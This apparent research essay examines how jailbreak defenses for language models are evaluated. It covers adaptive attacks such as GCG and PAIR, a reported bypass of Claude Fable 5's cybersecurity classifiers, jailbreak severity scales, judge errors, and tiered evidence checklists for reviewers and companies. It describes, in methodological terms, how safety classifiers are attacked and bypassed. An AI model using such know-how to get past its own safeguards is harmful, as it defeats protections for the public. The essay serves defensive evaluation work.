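Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten attacks "adaptive red teaming", but the test was static because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request only once, without feedback from the probe. They had first tried an iterative version modeled on PAIR and found it not significantly better. The defense is already in use, but they acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

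Anthropic had people attack its classifiers but used a narrow set of weapons questions. Google tested its probes on much more varied inputs but did not report a comparable attack by people.

### A bypass of Claude Fable 5

Companies also report on safeguards when they release a model. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is available to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations to apply for access to it. The earlier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already shown how much a safety claim depends on the definition of a jailbreak.

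Before Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and another model, and Anthropic suspended access to both for all users.

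Anthropic did not deny the bypass but argued that it was minor, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". An attacker can therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous, and by Anthropic's account this is all the Amazon researchers did.

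The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the company's figure that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. This is a static result for an attack the classifier was trained to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks variations on the technique. The announcement also does not give the number of attempts. Stronger evidence comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong", but does not give their attack budget or results.

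The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5's biology safeguards had the same problem at launch, when Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described the range of questions that triggered them as sometimes comically broad. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users may get a worse answer instead of a refusal, which counting only refusals would miss.

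### What the next system card reported

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 (September 2026), a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. It also reports that the safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than those of another model, Opus 5.

The claim about critical jailbreaks is narrower than it sounds, because less severe ones could exist without contradicting it. Its meaning depends on a scale that Anthropic had drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines four scores:

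- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets a 0, whatever its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

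This is a reasonable measure of danger but a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. The safeguard failed in the same way in both years. A bypass that reveals nothing new now may later work on a more dangerous request, and only further testing can show whether it does.

The Fable 5.1 release included one well-chosen baseline, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, so a difference between the two shows the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The post adds that every successful attack in the system card's tests ran on the fallback model that takes over after a block, so a test of the main model alone would have missed them all.

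OpenAI also filters in stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a quick check for dangerous topics in a conversation, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreaks directly. Refusal rates or breaks per query from the two systems would therefore be hard to compare, even if both companies used the same attackers.

### Any success, or the effort it takes

The Fable 5 dispute repeated an older disagreement over what counts as a successful jailbreak. When Anthropic published its first bounty results, the software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal had been a single universal jailbreak, and he thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed concerning gaps. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says that companies tend to count only a complete and reliable bypass, while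 many researchers count any method that produces restricted output, even inconsistently.

There are good reasons to count any successful jailbreak against a defense. Someone who already knows most of a dangerous process may need only one missing answer, and several partial jailbreaks can be combined. Even if an attack was hard to find, others can copy it once it is public. This standard is also hard to manipulate, whereas a company that decides for itself which jailbreaks are serious can dismiss each new one as minor.

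Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak. If that is right, an evaluation that only counts whether any jailbreak succeeded would fail both a filter that breaks at the first attempt and one that resists experts for weeks. Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes would separate the two, which matters because a company can use the extra time to notice an attacker, close the account and repair the filter. Anthropic argued in June that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

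Partial protection may also be worth more than it seems when an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful attacker, in which they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the model treats the steps as independent. A real attacker could retry the failed steps or look up the missing answers elsewhere, so the true protection is probably smaller.

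Effort is the more useful measure for a company choosing between imperfect safeguards, provided that the company looks at how long successful attacks took. Totals such as "thousands of hours" mostly count the time of people who failed. In the 2026 tests, the four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' own estimates. The only universal jailbreak that the bounty program found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These individual times better indicate how long a skilled attacker would need, but there are only five of them.

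Cunningham and colleagues also compare each system's shortest time to any high-risk break. The final system's was the longest, at 30 hours, but that system had only one break. The shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the two systems are equally hard to attack. Hours of human work may also become less meaningful as a measure. The experts who broke the third system used automated tools, and as these tools improve, the same attack will take a person less time.

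## What reviewers and AI companies should require

Reviewers could have caught many of the flaws in the earlier cases without inventing a new attack. For example, the JBShield paper's tables show that GCG did worse on two models after the designers adapted it to the defense. How much evidence a reviewer can fairly demand depends on the claim, so the requirements below come in three tiers: for any paper that proposes a defense, for a paper that claims robustness, and for a company that relies on a defense in a released product.

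### Existing guidance

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defenses of image classifiers. They included each item because following it would have revealed the flaws in several broken defenses they knew of. Most of the list also applies to language models.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined jailbreak tests, from the choice of requests to the judge, in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a position paper at ICML 2026. They showed how much small technical choices matter by running GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests. They varied only details that a careful researcher might set differently, such as the chat template (the hidden markers that separate the user's text from the model's). The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. They attribute a 14-point drop to compressing the model to 8 bits, but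 that comparison also changed the template. With the same template, the drop was 6 points, which could be chance.

In a second experiment, on Llama 2, GCG's attack success rate fell from 91% to 63% when the researchers failed to account for a single space at the start of the response. A team that made this mistake only when testing its defended model would wrongly attribute the drop to the defense.

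The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote its guidance for companies. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working.
3. Gather evidence that they work, using outsiders to collect or assess it.
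4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders.

Newer official guidance mostly covers other kinds of tests. An international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, but it excludes safeguard and red-team testing (NAAIMES, 2026). NIST's US draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated benchmarks.

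### Any paper that proposes a defense

A paper in this tier claims only that its defense stops some attacks. In the tables below, "published" marks items that existing guidance or research recommends, and "inferred" marks those based only on the earlier cases. The costs are rough estimates for a small open model.

| Evidence | Case it would have caught | Rough cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and number of attempts | JBShield, whose paper is unclear about which component the adapted attacks faced | A paragraph | Published |
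| Each attack's success on the undefended model, with the same judge and number of attempts | The conversation monitor that Pratap and colleagues tested only with the defense in place | At most twice the computing for the attacks | Published |
| Results on attack families and datasets that played no part in building the defense | Probes that were 99% accurate on familiar data but caught almost no HarmBench requests | Hours for a probe, more for a retrained model | Published for attacks, inferred for datasets |
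| False refusals, with the same settings that produced the ASR | Circuit breakers, which raised refusals on OR-Bench from 4% to 38.5% | 250 responses for XSTest | Published, except for the same settings |
| A simple defense for comparison, at a similar rate of false refusals | Two machine-optimized suffixes that did worse than a hand-written reminder | A day or less | Published, except for the similar rate |
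| A check of the judge against human labels, with and without the defense | The translation attack, with an ASR of 96% under one judge and 2.7% under another | About three hours per 100 responses | Published |
| The number of requests and a confidence interval | The claim by Pratap and colleagues that defenses sometimes make models less safe | Almost nothing | Published |
| The exact model version, precision, system prompt and chat template | Two 8-bit copies of CodeLlama with ASRs of 14.3% and 63.3% | An appendix | Published |

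Most of these items appear in the work of Carlini and colleagues or Beyer and colleagues. Evertz and colleagues also recommend exact model versions, and Arp and colleagues recommend simple baselines.

Checking the judge is probably the most neglected item relative to the effort it takes. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on 5.3 million responses. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to about 25 points, depending on the attack and model. Nobody labeled the responses by hand, so the comparison does not show which judge was wrong. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several judges and checking around 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense.

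They also show that human labels can change a conclusion. OpenAI had compared its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By the automated judge's count, o1 responded safely to about 87.5% and Claude to 78.9%, a highly significant difference. With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, which is not a significant difference. (Beyer and colleagues estimated the first pair from a graph. They still consider OpenAI's overall conclusion sound, because it also relied on larger internal tests.)

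A random sample of 100 responses is not ideal for checking the judge when the defense is strong. If the true attack success rate is 2%, the sample will contain about two jailbreaks, too few to measure how often the judge misses one. The team should instead check every response the judge labeled a success, plus a larger sample of those it labeled failures.

Beyer and colleagues also advise against testing on part of a dataset. Papers have used as few as 40 requests, often with no explanation of the selection. Using a subset saves the first team money, but later teams must repeat the older experiments on their own selection to make a fair comparison.

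### A paper that claims robustness

Words such as "robust" and "attack-agnostic" make a claim about attacks that the designers have not tried. A paper that uses them should meet the first tier's requirements and these:

| Evidence | Case it would have caught | Rough cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adaptive attack that does at least as well as every ordinary attack | JBShield, where ordinary GCG beat the adapted version on two models | Days of computing and several days of work | Published |
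| Signs that the attack has stopped improving, after tuning on the defended model | Circuit breakers, where better settings raised the ASR from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 | Two or more times the attack's computing | Published |
| The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds | DERTA, with 35.0% for the best automated attack and 68.3% for any of the six | Almost nothing | Published |
| The ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | Llama 2, which resisted every plain request once but gave in to half within 100 attempts | Up to 100 times as many responses, perhaps on fewer requests | Published for budgets in general |
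| Attacks by people who did not design the defense | Circuit breakers, with 51.7% for people and 5.4% for the best automated attack | From about 25 hours of work | Published for companies, inferred for papers |
| Code and weights that others can attack | JBShield, whose designers did not publish the formula for their adapted attacks | Several days | Published |

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether an attack has stopped improving. If the attack success rate rises, the original test was too short. Derya and Sunar could have used this check on RTV, where most failed attacks had reached the step limit.

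If an attack targets a set opening phrase, the tester should pick one that the defended model uses naturally. GCG and several other attacks search for a prompt that makes the response begin with such a phrase, usually "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post and measured how likely this opening was. It was extremely unlikely for many safety-trained models, including one with circuit breakers. An attack that aims for this phrase may fail on a model that would comply but begin its response differently.

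The time outside attackers need depends on how many requests they try. In the test by Li and colleagues, human attackers worked for at most 360 hours in total. One person spending up to 30 minutes on each of 50 requests needs at most 25 hours, and two university groups could attack each other's defenses for free. Researchers who can't arrange this can at least attack their own defense by hand, as Nasr and colleagues advise.

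The team that built a defense knows it best, so it should release its code rather than leave many later teams to rebuild it. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. The released code should be the version that produced the published results, and a single command should run the whole defense on a given input. The team may withhold a small secret, such as a key, if the defense's owner can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

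Sample size matters more when the claimed ASR is very low. Even if no attack succeeds, a team needs at least 381 requests for the 95% Wilson interval to lie entirely below 1%. AdvBench and HarmBench are large enough for this, but JailbreakBench is not.

### A company that relies on a defense

A company deciding whether to release a product needs to know the remaining risk as well as how the defense performs in a test.

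| Evidence | Case it would have caught | Rough cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement, written before testing, of what the safeguards must prevent and what counts as failure | The dispute over whether the Fable 5 bypass was serious | Staff time | Published, except for the timing |
| Tests of the complete released system, including any fallback model | Constitutional Classifiers, with human attacks on one system and low refusal rates from another | A repeat of the main tests after each major change | Published |
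| Attacks by outside experts, with the time each success took | The third classifier system, which experts broke after bounty participants had failed | Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 paid $55,000, not counting staff | Published for outsiders and effort |
| False alarms on real traffic, with separate figures for the users most affected | The 2025 classifiers, whose small average increase in refusals hid a larger one on chemistry questions | Labeling several thousand conversations | Inferred |
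| A schedule for new tests and a rule for when to act | The new Fable 5 classifier, whose 99% figure covers only the known technique | A permanent budget | Published |
| An argument that connects the test results to the decision | Totals such as "thousands of hours", which do not show how long a skilled attacker needs | Probably weeks of work | Published |

The second item is consistent with Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which points out that users interact with complete applications, not just models. Outside testers also need enough access to measure a baseline. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK institute both prototypes of its safeguards and test models without guardrails. A tester with both can run the same attack on the defended and undefended systems.

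*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by UK AISI and several partners, gives an example of the last item. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical company first estimates how much harm people would cause without its AI model, based on how much time the harm takes and how many people would spend that time. It then estimates the harm with an unprotected model, which saves them time. Red-teamers measure how much time the safeguards add back, and the company uses this to estimate the harm with the protected model. The risk added by the release is this third estimate minus the first.

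This method is useful because it converts hours of attack work into a figure that a company can compare with a limit it has set. Its weakness is that it relies on a guess about how many people would be willing to spend a given amount of time on an attack. Red-teaming cannot measure that number, so a company should report how the result changes under different guesses.

The estimate also goes out of date. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends a continuous measure of risk after release, such as repeated tests or a standing bounty for jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A company that had measured its safeguards only by the hours of human work needed to break them would have needed to test them again.

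### Questions for a reviewer

The first two tiers reduce to thirteen questions. To show how they work, here is an invented abstract:

> We present a lightweight filter that detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. On 100 AdvBench requests to Llama 3 8B, it lowers the average success rate of GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN from 40% to 1%. A version of GCG adapted to the filter succeeds on 2% of requests. The filter does not change scores on standard exam questions. It is therefore robust to unseen and adaptive attacks.

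Questions 9 to 12 apply only because the abstract claims robustness. The last question is inferred from the cases.

| Question | Answer for the invented abstract |
|---|---|
| 1. What does the attacker want, know and control, and how many attempts are allowed? | Not stated |
| 2. How often does each attack succeed without the defense, under the same conditions? | An average only, and nothing for the adapted attack |
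| 3. Which attacks and datasets did the designers keep out of training and tuning? | Not stated, although the abstract says "unseen" |
| 4. How many harmless requests does the system refuse at the settings used for the ASR? | Not stated, and exam questions rarely look harmful |
| 5. Does a simple defense do as well at a similar rate of false refusals? | Not stated |
| 6. How often does the judge agree with people, with and without the defense? | Not stated |
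| 7. How many requests were there, and how wide is the interval? | 100 requests, no interval |
| 8. Which exact model and settings did the team use? | Only the name and size |
| 9. Does the adaptive attack beat every ordinary one, and has it stopped improving? | Unclear |
| 10. On how many requests does any attack succeed, and how does this grow with more attempts? | Not stated |
| 11. Who else attacked the defense, and for how long? | Nobody mentioned |
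| 12. Can a stranger run the complete defense with one command? | Not stated |
| 13. Do the answers support the wording of the abstract? | No |

An abstract has little space, so the reviewer should look for the missing answers in the paper, but two problems are already visible. First, the 1% average could mean that one attack succeeded on 3 of 100 requests and the others on none, and the confidence interval for that attack would extend to about 8.5%. Second, the adapted GCG, at 2%, would then be weaker than an ordinary attack, so its result would be weak evidence of robustness.

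If the designers can't run more tests, they can change the last sentence. They could write that the filter blocked most of the GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN prompts they tried on Llama 3 8B, and that they did not test repeated attempts or human attackers. If the paper also answers the first eight questions well, a reviewer could reasonably accept it.

### Small budgets

Beyer and colleagues present arguments against their own position, the first being that larger datasets would make the research harder for universities to afford and slow down the testing of new ideas. A single GCG attack needs hundreds of thousands of passes through the model. PAIR needs less compute, but it can still take 60 responses each from the target, the attacking model and the judge for every request. Beyer and colleagues also note that small samples can be enough when an effect is large, and that 100 well-chosen questions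 can predict a model's score on an exam benchmark of more than 15,000.

This argument is stronger for attacks than for defenses. If an attack succeeds on 48 of 50 requests, the 95% interval is about 87% to 99%, so the attack clearly works. A defense that cuts the ASR from 80% to 20% on 50 requests also clearly helps against that attack. But 50 requests are too few to show that almost nothing gets through. The exam result may not carry over either, because it concerns ordinary ability rather than resistance to attack.

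A team can also save money by running the cheapest tests first, such as plain repetition and hand-written templates. If one of them breaks the defense, the team can skip the expensive tests until it has a better version. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes similar advice from the French evaluation institute, which says that evaluators with limited resources should first ask which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

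### Cheap benchmarks that everyone can use

A fixed benchmark lets many groups compare defenses with little effort, whereas tailoring an attack to each defense produces results that nobody can rank. Beyer and colleagues add that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed measures. For example, improvements developed on one image dataset often carry over to others.

Fixed benchmarks are useful for comparing versions of the same defense and for discarding ideas that fail against even old attacks. The example from image recognition gives them weaker support, because attackers adapt to a new defense in a way that ordinary images don't adapt to a new classifier. Beyer and colleagues themselves partly blame faulty evaluations for the slow progress on adversarial images. A paper can therefore report a fixed benchmark for comparison, as long as it does not treat the result as evidence of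 how the defense would perform against adaptive attackers.

They also doubt that anyone will find a fully objective judge, because language is ambiguous. But a team can still use an imperfect judge if it has measured how often the judge is wrong.

### The risk of publishing attacks

Detailed attack results can help people misuse a model. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED in July 2026, recommends giving different readers different levels of detail. The public would get a general description of the method and data, while developers and trusted government bodies could receive the jailbreaks themselves through secure channels. Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer.

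A paper can meet most of these requirements without printing a working jailbreak prompt. It can still report the type of attack, the attack budget, the success rate and the judge's errors. The code for the defense is usually safer to release than the code for the attack. Adaptive attacks are the exception, because readers need the details to tell whether the attack was strong. Reviewers could inspect those details in confidence, but readers would then have to trust the reviewers.

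AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak, and that many existing programs require overly broad secrecy agreements. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs at AI companies and legal protection for outside testers. A company that wants credit for outside testing should adopt all three.

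### The checklist as a ritual

The first item on the 2019 checklist is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues write that a useless defense could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defenses known at the time did not satisfy them all.

An appendix added to a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist line by line, but some answers lack the information requested. The threat model entry states that the defense has no adversary detector or denoiser, but it does not specify what the attacker wants or can do. The entry for accuracy without an attack is "We reported." Other entries have more substance, including one on an attack designed for that model, but a reviewer who checked only whether the entries were filled in would have missed the difference.

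Research on image classifiers had the same problem, since the designers of most of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already run tests they called adaptive. The Canadian guidance also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming.

Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers helps somewhat. Designers who ran only a weak adaptive attack can still answer yes when asked whether they ran one. The weakness is harder to hide if they must report the attack's success rate on the undefended model, how that attack compares with ordinary attacks, and what happens when its steps are doubled. Even then, a team can meet every requirement and miss an attack that an outsider would find in an afternoon, so the requirements are better suited to rejecting unsupported claims than to certifying that a defense is secure.
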